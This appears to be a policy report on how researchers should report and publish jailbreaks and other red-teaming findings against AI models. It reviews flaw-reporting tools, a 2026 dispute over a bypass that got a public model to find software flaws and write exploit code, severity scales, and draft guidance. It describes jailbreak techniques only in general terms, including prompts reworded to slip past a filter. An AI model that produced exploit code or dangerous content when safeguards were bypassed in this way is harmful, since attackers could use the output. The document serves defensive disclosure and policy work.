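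The standard is less useful to a student who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account because, as Adan and colleagues observe, it assumes the evaluator already has enough access. They also found that people who contribute to a test do not necessarily control it. In an international exercise on AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers designed new tasks and translated test data, but there is no record that they ran the models. The people who write the prompts may therefore have little say in who sees them. A joint project can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the terms of release before anyone collects data.

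### When one flaw affects many developers

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on open-weight models also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies. They told the companies before publishing. Notifying a few well-known developers was manageable, but the same flaw might affect dozens of others, along with every business that has built a product on one of their models.

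A researcher who finds such a flaw often has to report it many times. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and fewer still knew about CERT/CC and similar centres.

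Developers cannot be relied on to warn each other. The survey found little evidence that they share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both. Under the arrangement that Dziemian and colleagues used, no company received the attacks used on a competitor's closed model, although those attacks might have worked on its own models too. The two government institutes had all the data, so they could compare the companies. Transluce may contact other developers if it thinks a vulnerability will transfer to their models, but its policy does not require it to.

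FLARE-AI is also a reporting tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built to solve this problem. The researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and names the affected models. The tool suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that should know, and the researcher chooses which of them receive the report. The tool asks early on whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If so, it directs the researcher to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.

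The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including several leading developers, and some organisations have committed to receive reports through the tool. The team has not yet shown that the tool leads more people to report flaws or developers to fix them faster. A single system for sending out reports of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. To reduce that risk, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak might first send every developer a short description, then give the working prompt only to those who confirm that they need it.

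Timing is harder when a flaw affects several developers' models. Suppose a researcher follows a 60-day rule and reports a jailbreak to one company on 1 March. On 10 April they learn that it also works on a second company's model. If they publish on 30 April, the second company will have had only 20 days. If they give it the full 60 days, publication moves to 9 June, and they might find a third affected company before then. Testing more models at the start would reduce this problem, but the researcher would need an account with each company and might break more of their terms of service. A fixed final date, announced to every recipient, would at least prevent repeated late discoveries from postponing publication indefinitely.

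## What did the Fable 5 dispute show about reporting a jailbreak?

In June 2026, a private report about one jailbreak led the US government to restrict an AI model, and its developer, Anthropic, shut the model off worldwide for nearly three weeks. The government, Anthropic and outside experts disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no accepted scale for rating it. Anthropic has since drafted a scale, and publishing a jailbreak can by itself raise its severity rating.

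### How Amazon's finding reached the White House

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, with much stricter safeguards against hacking requests.

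Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. The fullest accounts of what followed are Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and *The week that changed AI* by Herrera and Nolan (2026). Both rely heavily on unnamed sources, so the last column of the table shows where each claim comes from.

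| When (US Eastern time) | Who told whom | What they said | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic told the government | Fable 5 was coming; officials did not object | A source close to Anthropic |
| Date unknown | Amazon told Anthropic | Its researchers had bypassed the safeguards | Herrera and Nolan |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | The same finding, and a wider worry about the hacking abilities of all the leading models | Two sources familiar with Amazon |
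| 11–12 June | At least five other companies called senior officials | Concerns about the model | Sources who spoke to Axios |
| 12 June, early | Officials spoke to Anthropic for hours | It should withdraw the model | An official |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government called Anthropic | It had 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic | No foreign national could use either model without government approval | Anthropic |

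The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The record does not establish when Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan wrote that it did so promptly. Jeremy Kahn (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, wrote three days after the order that neither the date nor Amazon's reason for testing the model was clear yet. Anthropic had at most two days to respond before the White House heard. The usual 90-day rule for software only delays publication, so Amazon did not break it by alerting the government.

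The two sides also disagree about Friday's talks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). Both accounts could be honest, since if Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and kept the model online, officials could easily have taken that as a refusal.

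In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. But the company already had a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It had privately shared a research paper on the bypass with Luta Security founder Katie Moussouris, who has designed vulnerability reporting programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon. Her account suggests that she received it before the order. Anthropic therefore probably knew what Amazon had found, though it may not have known how officials interpreted the finding.

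The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cited a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report might have had less effect if it had concerned a company that officials trusted more.

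### How serious was the bypass?

The bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote a proof of concept, which is code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on this ability. Defenders use such code to understand a flaw and check a repair, but attackers can develop it into an attack.

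Sacks argued that the safeguards were all that separated a consumer product from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious. Concern about those abilities also explains why the government acted against only one company. An official told Axios that other models were less capable than Mythos, so the administration did not see them as national security threats.

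To see what the bypass added to the tools attackers already had, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only requests within its "safety margin", which were probably harmless.

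Moussouris went further in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She did not consider the reported jailbreak a bypass at all, because the researchers had asked for help that defenders need every day. They had tested the model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws, and had needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. Her view deserves weight because she had read the paper and had long experience of similar disputes. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which she told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

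Kahn reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. So although the letter is good evidence of what other models could do, it is weak evidence of what Amazon had found.

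A senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to a *Politico* report relayed by We Got This Covered. The NSA's verification could confirm that the technique worked without showing that it gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had the better evidence on what the bypass added, although it ran the comparison with weaker models itself and had a strong interest in the result. That comparison cannot settle what a later bypass might release, which was part of the government's worry.

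### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the company at first said it had already fixed the problem. A US official told Axios that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA found its first changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

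By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris was too pessimistic when she predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but she was right that trying would make the model worse for defenders.

Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless the agency thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

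President Trump's January 2025 order on AI discarded a plan for the Commerce Department to collect red-teaming results for powerful models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Without that channel, the finding reached senior officials because Amazon's chief executive happened to be on a call with them. An independent researcher with the same result would probably have had to email the developer and wait.

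### What happened to a confidential report

Amazon shared its finding privately, as cautious researchers usually do, but the technique stayed secret for less than a week. Within a few days, Anthropic, an outside reviewer, the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department had all heard about the finding. Anthropic then outlined the technique in a public statement, and Moussouris's article gave the details to explain why she thought it was harmless.

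A researcher who reports a jailbreak therefore cannot assume that the report will stay with its first recipient. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response. This is sensible for a serious finding, and it makes officials less likely to hear about one first from a competitor. But a report to Anthropic may also reach the government, so it should state what the researcher tested, what the model produced and whether other models can do the same. Otherwise, officials who receive only a summary could mistake a minor finding for a dangerous one.

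The researcher may also lose control over who explains the finding. Kahn relayed a claim from an unnamed source that Anthropic had angered White House officials by choosing a reviewer, Moussouris, whom they regarded as a partisan opponent. A reviewer whom both sides had accepted in advance would have been harder to dismiss.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is meant to give companies and governments a common way to describe how dangerous a jailbreak is. It covers only hacking, so it would not rate a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon. It also excludes techniques that reveal Claude's system prompt, which Anthropic publishes itself.

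Each jailbreak gets a score on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
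| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the jailbreak into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or almost anyone could find it |

The total determines a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

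Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough to need an urgent response, because nobody can fix the problem soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another. This stops a company from calculating a high score and then arguing it down. But a company could still give a low score for capability gain at the start, and the draft does not require an independent assessor. Capability gain was what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

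By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same work. An official who rejected that comparison would rate it higher on the same scale. But by using the scale, both sides would at least have seen that they disagreed about which other models to compare, and they could have tested that together.

### The same output, scored at different times

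Anthropic illustrates how capability gain affects the rest of the score with a hypothetical jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before the flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the capability gain would have been large. A technique that could find only this flaw would score zero for breadth, which would reduce the total. Assessors could still raise the final level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software can justify an urgent response by itself.

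Public scanners now find the flaw, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain. Scoring would stop at CJS-0, before the other three axes, even though the model's output has not changed.

A severity score therefore needs a date to be useful. A researcher could hold back a serious finding and score it again a year later, when other tools might have made it safe to publish. The wait could be shorter for AI models, since Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos within months. Some findings would also need a new score sooner, because publication can raise their severity overnight.

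### How publication raises the score

When someone posts a secret jailbreak online, its discoverability score goes from zero to the maximum. This raises its total score and may move it up a level, even though the model behaves as before.

Publication matters most for a jailbreak that is hard to find and gives attackers something new. One with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 even when published, and one that almost anyone could find already has the full score for discoverability. The Amazon finding probably fit both descriptions, since its requests resembled ordinary defensive work, so secrecy would have protected very little. Researchers can roughly estimate the danger publication would add by scoring a jailbreak twice, once as a secret and once as if it were public, and taking the difference. They can then weigh that danger against what defenders would learn.

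Anthropic also plans to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks. A company that followed the scores mechanically would fix a published jailbreak sooner than an identical one that a careful researcher had kept secret, which would reward the less careful researcher. A company could avoid this by basing its deadline for a fix on the score the jailbreak would have if it leaked.

It makes sense to plan for a leak or for somebody else finding the same jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a method that the UK's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026 to make jailbreaks easier to find. Two months later, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A trusted reporter's promise to keep a technique secret does not stop others from finding it. A discoverability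 score of zero may therefore understate the risk when attackers could use similar methods.

### The four axes proposed by CNAS

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its own four axes as part of a proposal for a standing government process to handle jailbreaks. The axes cover every kind of dangerous request, not only hacking, and CNAS did not turn them into a numerical score.

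| What it measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak releases | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within one subject or across several |
| Effort needed to attack someone with it | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Length and type of interaction | No separate axis | Depth, from one message to a long task by an AI agent |
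| How many people could get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth matters because many serious attacks need more than one answer. A jailbreak that works for one message might reveal a useful fact, but an AI agent could carry out much of a break-in if the jailbreak kept working through a long task. Anthropic's measure of breadth partly accounts for this, since a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to work on every step of an attack.

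CNAS's diffusion axis is more useful than discoverability for deciding what to publish. CNAS separates publishing a technique from publishing a prompt, and treats the prompt as wider diffusion because people can copy it. Anthropic's draft does not make this distinction. Under the CNAS approach, a researcher who describes the general idea but withholds the working text has done something measurably safer. Many researchers already do this, but the approach assumes that readers cannot easily rebuild the prompt from the description.

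### Developments since July

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, made a second proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its proposal may have grown out of the draft those companies were working on.

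Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for hacking, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels day and night. Its announcements did not mention rewards, legal protection or any plan to publish the reports and their scores. Publishing the scores alone would let outsiders see how often Anthropic rates a jailbreak of its own model as serious.

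A shared scale could narrow disputes over how severe a jailbreak is, but people who report jailbreaks would still need developers to commit to deadlines. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, he describes developers who listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for a fix and don't promise to act.

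In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI also estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In its July tests, the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300.

These results make Anthropic's scale harder to apply, because capability gain depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. If an easily jailbroken competitor counts as an existing tool, then a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives an attacker the same help scores zero, and the least protected model becomes the baseline for scoring all the others. If only the competitor's ordinary answers count, the same jailbreak could score much higher. Anthropic's draft compares jailbreaks with widely available tools, but it does not specify whether those include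 models that must be jailbroken first.

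## How could a government write guidance on releasing red-teaming data?

A government could adapt much of its guidance from existing rules on reporting software flaws. These rules cover how to contact a developer, how long to wait before publishing and when prosecutors should not charge a researcher. They offer much less help with deciding which prompts, outputs and tools a researcher may publish, so the government would have to write most of that part itself.

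### Existing texts to build on

The closest British text is *From bugs to bypasses*, which the AI Security Institute wrote in September 2025 with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency. It extends the approach of the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* to jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies want developers to set a clear scope for their reporting programmes and deal with known weaknesses before launch, and they want reports to be easy to track and reproduce. Rowe adds in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that developers need mature security processes first, or they may mishandle the reports they receive.

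This advice is mainly about running a reporting programme. The agencies left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public the programmes should be.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, recommends that developers publish a policy on how to report flaws to the company and the public, and promise not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts. NIST counts weaknesses in safeguards as "model flaws", so the draft covers jailbreaks that the Justice Department's 2022 policy may miss. A footnote treats jailbreaking as unauthorised use of a model rather than unauthorised access. Courts need not follow the footnote, but a researcher accused under the CFAA could cite it.

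The NIST draft is voluntary and mainly for developers. It covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, which leaves out most research on bias. It advises developers to publish as much about their own evaluations as they safely can, but it does not explain how an outsider with 200 working attack prompts should decide which ones to withhold.

Dutch prosecutors focus on how the researcher behaved. *What is ethical hacking / Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2024), from the Dutch public prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie), sets out three questions: whether the person acted in a substantial public interest, whether they went no further than necessary, and whether there was a less intrusive way to achieve the same goal.

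Openbaar Ministerie's *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden* (2020) describes three court cases that depended on these questions. In each case, the judges accepted that the hacker had served the public interest but still ruled against him. In the first, a hacker used an overheard password to read more medical records than the one or two he needed to prove his point, and his co-defendant phoned a broadcaster immediately after telling the company that managed the data. In the second, the hacker copied the details of 80,000 people and went to the media without telling the organisation. In the third, the hacker properly alerted a hospital through a journalist he trusted to warn it before publishing, but then logged in again and searched for a celebrity's records.

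These questions can be used for AI because they do not depend on the type of flaw. But the cases concern break-ins and reports, not the release of a dataset. The Dutch policy also does not grant permission to look for flaws. The Dutch NCSC's *Finding vulnerabilities in IT systems* states that nobody may do so in other people's systems without the owner's consent.

The US government has the most useful wording. Since 2020, *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* from CISA, the federal cyber security agency, has required most civilian agencies to publish a policy for people who find flaws in their systems. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* gives them a text to copy, in which each agency promises to treat good-faith research as "authorized" and not to pursue legal action. The registry for .gov addresses uses almost the same words in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy*.

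A federal agency can make this promise only about systems it has the right to let people test, which excludes a company's public chatbot. The template's rule that testers must stop as soon as they confirm that a flaw exists also needs changing for AI, because someone studying a jailbreak has to repeat it to find out how often it works.

### Who and what should the guidance cover?

A government could protect only accredited researchers, whom it could identify and remove from the scheme if they broke the rules. But this would exclude many students, artists and hobbyists. CISA forbids agencies from limiting testing to vetted people or US citizens. AI guidance could apply the same rule to testing and publishing, and require identity checks only for people who request dangerous material.

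Stanford HAI would base the scope on what a company's terms prohibit, which lets companies influence what is covered. If a company has no rule about chatbots that encourage delusions, research on that problem might not be covered. A drafter can avoid this by covering research on harmful behaviour whether or not the developer forbids that behaviour.

> *Illustrative wording:* This guidance is for anyone who tests an AI model for behaviour that could harm people or that its developer forbids. It covers the prompts, outputs, success rates, methods and tools that the testing produces. It does not permit anyone to make, keep or share material that is illegal to possess.

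The last sentence is mainly about sexual images of children. Only legislation can create an exemption for testers who need to generate them.

### How does a researcher show good faith?

CISA tells agencies to judge good faith from a person's actions, statements and results. Its definition, like the Justice Department's, covers only people who test "solely" to investigate a flaw, though "mainly" would be fairer. CISA also counts a tester who stumbles on a flaw outside the permitted systems as acting in good faith, but not one who deliberately looks for flaws there.

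Dutch courts can consider a hacker's motives only if the hacker has explained them. A short research plan written before the test would provide that explanation, and would be more convincing than an explanation written after a complaint. The guidance should not require a plan, because people sometimes discover jailbreaks by accident.

The Dutch test of necessity also needs adapting. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports state how often a prompt produces the bad output, which takes repeated attempts to measure. If a jailbreak works in 30 of 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. With 120 successes in 200 attempts, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The extra 150 attempts are therefore reasonable, but the tester doesn't need to keep 120 sets of instructions for making a poison. They could record whether the model complied each time and save a few answers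 for checking.

> *Illustrative wording:* Researchers act in good faith if they test mainly to improve safety or inform the public, produce no more dangerous material than the test requires, and follow this guidance when they report and publish. A plan written before the test is evidence of good faith, but the lack of one is not evidence of bad faith.

The developer should not have the final word on whether someone met this standard.

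### Which data may researchers release?

The guidance needs to rate an attack separately from the answers it produced, because fixing the model stops the attack from working, but the answers can still be misused. NIST already looks at what a model adds to attackers' existing tools in its draft, and the guidance's writers could apply the same test to each part of a dataset. The table illustrates how this might work.

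| Severity | Attack prompts and tools | Model outputs | Description and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: adds almost nothing to what people can easily find or do | Publish at once | Publish at once, without personal details | Publish at once |
| Moderate: real help with limited harm, such as tricking a shopping agent into a false refund | Publish after a fix or at the end of the waiting period | Remove details that would help an attacker | Publish at the same time, or sooner if users need a warning |
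| High: substantial help with mass killing or a major cyberattack | Share only with those who need it for a repair, until the attack gives no meaningful help | Do not publish | Publish in general terms after the waiting period |

A high-severity attack on an open-weight model might have to stay secret indefinitely. The severity rating could also depend on the product. A trick that makes a model ignore its instructions may be trivial on a recipe website but serious in an agent that can spend a customer's money. When researchers do not know where a model is in use, they could base the rating on the most harmful use they have good reason to expect and state that assumption.

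Researchers would make the first rating, with a specialist's advice if the material concerned weapons. Disagreements would be common. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a red-teamer, want an independent expert to hear appeals against developers' ratings. The company would need a senior manager's approval to overrule the expert, and would include each such decision in published statistics. The same expert could review a researcher's rating if a developer thought it too low.

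> *Illustrative wording:* Rate attacks and outputs separately, by how much help each would give beyond what is already easily available. Record your reasons and the date. If specialists disagree about whether an item is high severity, treat it as such until an independent reviewer decides.

### How long should researchers wait?

Governments and security organisations differ on how long researchers should wait before publishing a flaw. Virus Bulletin's *Dutch disclosure guidelines* (2013) reported that the Netherlands suggested 60 days for software and six months for hardware, which takes longer to repair. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* describes 45 to 90 days as the normal range. CISA tells agencies that anything over 90 days starts to be unreasonable, and that they should not try to limit publication once they have fixed the flaw.

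Any fixed waiting period before publication is harder to justify for AI flaws, because patches are often only partial and, as CSET found, can be expensive or make the system perform worse. Yet Anthropic blocked the reported Fable 5 technique within about three weeks. Sixty days would give most companies time to add a filter, though probably not to solve the underlying problem, and a longer wait would mostly delay publication.

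The period should start with the researcher's first attempt to contact the developer, as CERT/CC's does. If it started only when the developer acknowledged the report, the developer could delay publication by ignoring it, and some developers never answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that it produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may fear creating a record that someone could later use to prove negligence.

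But a dangerous prompt is still unsafe to publish if the company doesn't reply. When the period ends, the researcher should be free to reveal that the flaw exists and that the company did not respond, but should still withhold a high-severity attack. This puts pressure on the company without giving the attack to people who might use it.

Deadlines can also be flexible. In a survey that CISA cites, more than nine in ten security researchers wanted some deadline for a repair, but only 18% of those who expected one thought it should apply in all circumstances. Two hackers planned to demonstrate a flaw in modems from KPN, a Dutch internet provider, at a conference in April 2013. KPN contacted the manufacturer the day it was told and arranged to update its customers' modems by the end of March.

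> *Illustrative wording:* Wait 60 days from your first attempt to contact the developer, unless you both agree on another date. If you receive no personal reply within 14 days, contact the national coordinator. You may warn the public sooner if people are already suffering harm. A high-severity attack or output may still be unsafe to publish after the waiting period ends.

### Who should receive reports?

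The developer usually needs the details of a flaw before anyone else does. If the flaw affects several companies, the researcher needs someone to help share the details with them. A regulator could do this, but researchers may hesitate to report to a body that could also investigate them. An intelligence agency has the technical expertise, but it also has a reason to keep an attack secret if it could use it.

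To deal with a similar conflict, CISA's directive forbids agencies to send reported flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. In CISA's template, agencies also promise to use reports only for defence and not to share a reporter's name without permission. AI guidance needs both the ban and these promises, because a jailbreak of a foreign company's model could interest a spy agency.

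CERT/CC is the most obvious American candidate. It has decades of experience in coordinating repairs and no power to punish anyone. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reported that CERT/CC is connecting the FLARE-AI reporting tool to its system. CERT/CC could then give an AI flaw a standard reference number and warn every affected supplier. But the tool was at an early stage when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

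Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would tell all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. It would verify the identity of everyone who submits a report. CISA, by contrast, requires agencies to accept anonymous reports and judge them on their merits. Anonymity is the better default for people with reason to fear a lawsuit. The coordinator could still check identities before paying a reward or giving someone another researcher's data.

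Confidentiality agreements can also prevent a report from reaching everyone who needs it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements for biological jailbreaks do not clearly allow participants to tell a second company about the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 does allow this. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement and publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic.

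The guidance could read, "Report a flaw to the developer, and also to the coordinator if it may affect other companies. The coordinator will accept anonymous reports, use them only to protect people and share your identity only with your permission. No confidentiality agreement should stop you from warning an affected developer or a responsible public authority."

### What legal effect should compliance have?

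Guidance without legal effect would help a cautious university approve a study, but it would not settle what happens after a complaint. The Dutch policy is a useful middle course. In principle, prosecutors do not open a criminal investigation when an ethical hacker reports a flaw to the organisation affected. If they do investigate and find that the person followed the policy, they normally drop the case on the ground that the person should never have been a suspect, which is better for the researcher than dropping it for lack of evidence.

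A statute gives firmer protection than official guidance, which alone cannot cancel a company's right to sue or close an account. According to Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law*, Belgium protects people who report flaws even when the organisation has no disclosure policy. Stanford HAI argues that lawmakers should impose safe harbours if companies do not adopt them voluntarily. A government could start with companies that want public contracts, an approach Klyman and colleagues proposed for military bug bounties.

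Careless drafting could remove much of the protection. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* includes a condition that researchers comply with all applicable laws. If a government used that condition, a researcher who was unsure whether jailbreaking was legal would be no better off. The promise of protection therefore has to specify the conduct it covers. Prosecutors and the officials who enforce export controls also have to sign it, because a standards agency such as NIST cannot bind them.

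> *Illustrative wording:* Prosecutors will not normally investigate or charge anyone for testing or publishing that follows this guidance. Failure to follow it is not, by itself, evidence of an offence. Companies that supply AI models to the government must promise not to sue, or close the accounts of, researchers who follow this guidance.

### Three invented cases

A student downloads an open-weight model and finds 40 prompts that make it insult people's haircuts. Under the illustrative rules, the student can publish the prompts, answers and success rates immediately, because they used no company's servers and anyone can already write an insult. They might tell the developer as a courtesy, but delaying publication would achieve little because the developer cannot fix copies that people already have.

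The student should still check the model's licence and replace the names of real people. If some answers attack an ethnic group, hate speech laws in some countries may restrict what the student can post. None of this requires a severity panel or a 60-day delay, and guidance that imposed them on every jailbreak would discourage a lot of harmless work.

**A universal jailbreak of a deployed model.** A team finds a piece of text that gets Company A's model to answer 46 of 50 forbidden requests, including several about serious cyberattacks. The same text gets Company B's model to answer 31 of the 50. The team rates the attack as high severity and contacts both companies and the coordinator on 1 March 2027. The team first sends a short description and offers the working text to security staff who confirm their identity.

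Company A replies on 3 March and adds a filter on 2 April. The team then tries 20 slightly reworded versions and six still work, so the company has blocked the example without fixing the flaw. Company B does not reply, so on 15 March the team asks the coordinator to contact the company. On 30 April, 60 days after the first contact, the team may publish a general account of the flaw, both success rates and what each company did, but it should keep the attack itself private.

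The team should name Company B but leave out anything that would help someone rebuild the attack. Naming the company would show attackers which model to try, but its customers need to know that the safeguards are weak. Also, a company that could stay anonymous by ignoring reports would have little reason to answer them.

Suppose a university laboratory has 3,000 conversations with a chatbot, which complied with a forbidden request in 900 of them. Sixty answers seem to contain usable details about making a nerve agent. The developer has since fixed the model, but the answers are still just as useful to a poisoner, so the 60-day period is irrelevant to them.

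The laboratory should ask specialists to check the 60 answers and look for any others the team missed. It should not test whether the instructions work. If the specialists confirm the danger, the laboratory removes the answers, along with any prompt that still produces them on another model. But it keeps a row for each conversation, marked "complied, answer withheld". If it deleted the 60 rows, the apparent success rate would fall from 30% to about 28.6%, and readers could not tell why.

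Before offering the withheld answers even to approved researchers, the laboratory would need advice on export controls and on whether it may lawfully keep the material, which in Britain could depend on terrorism law. If nobody has a good reason to use the answers, the safest choice may be to destroy them and publish the specialists' description of how they rated them.

### Should government agencies authorise disclosure?

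In June 2026, CNAS proposed a much larger role for the US government. The Commerce Department's CAISI and the NSA would run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack, try variants, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. They would also share information within government and "authorize public disclosure in a manner that minimizes security risk". Depending on the rating, the response could range from a patch to withdrawing a model from the public.

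Much of this would be valuable. In the Fable 5 dispute, officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether weaker models could do the same work as Fable 5, and a neutral laboratory could have tested this before anyone restricted the model. Government specialists may also know whether a model's answer about weapons is accurate when an outside researcher cannot safely check. The agencies could test attacks on many models and find affected companies that the researcher had missed.

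CNAS does not specify whether "authorize" means that researchers would need permission to publish or that the agencies would only decide what to release themselves. It also sets no deadline for a decision, grounds for refusal or right of appeal. If researchers needed permission, the government would be licensing speech in advance, which US courts treat with particular suspicion. The plan would also conflict with the approach CISA has required of other agencies since 2020, which lets them ask people who report vulnerabilities to delay disclosure but not otherwise restrict it.

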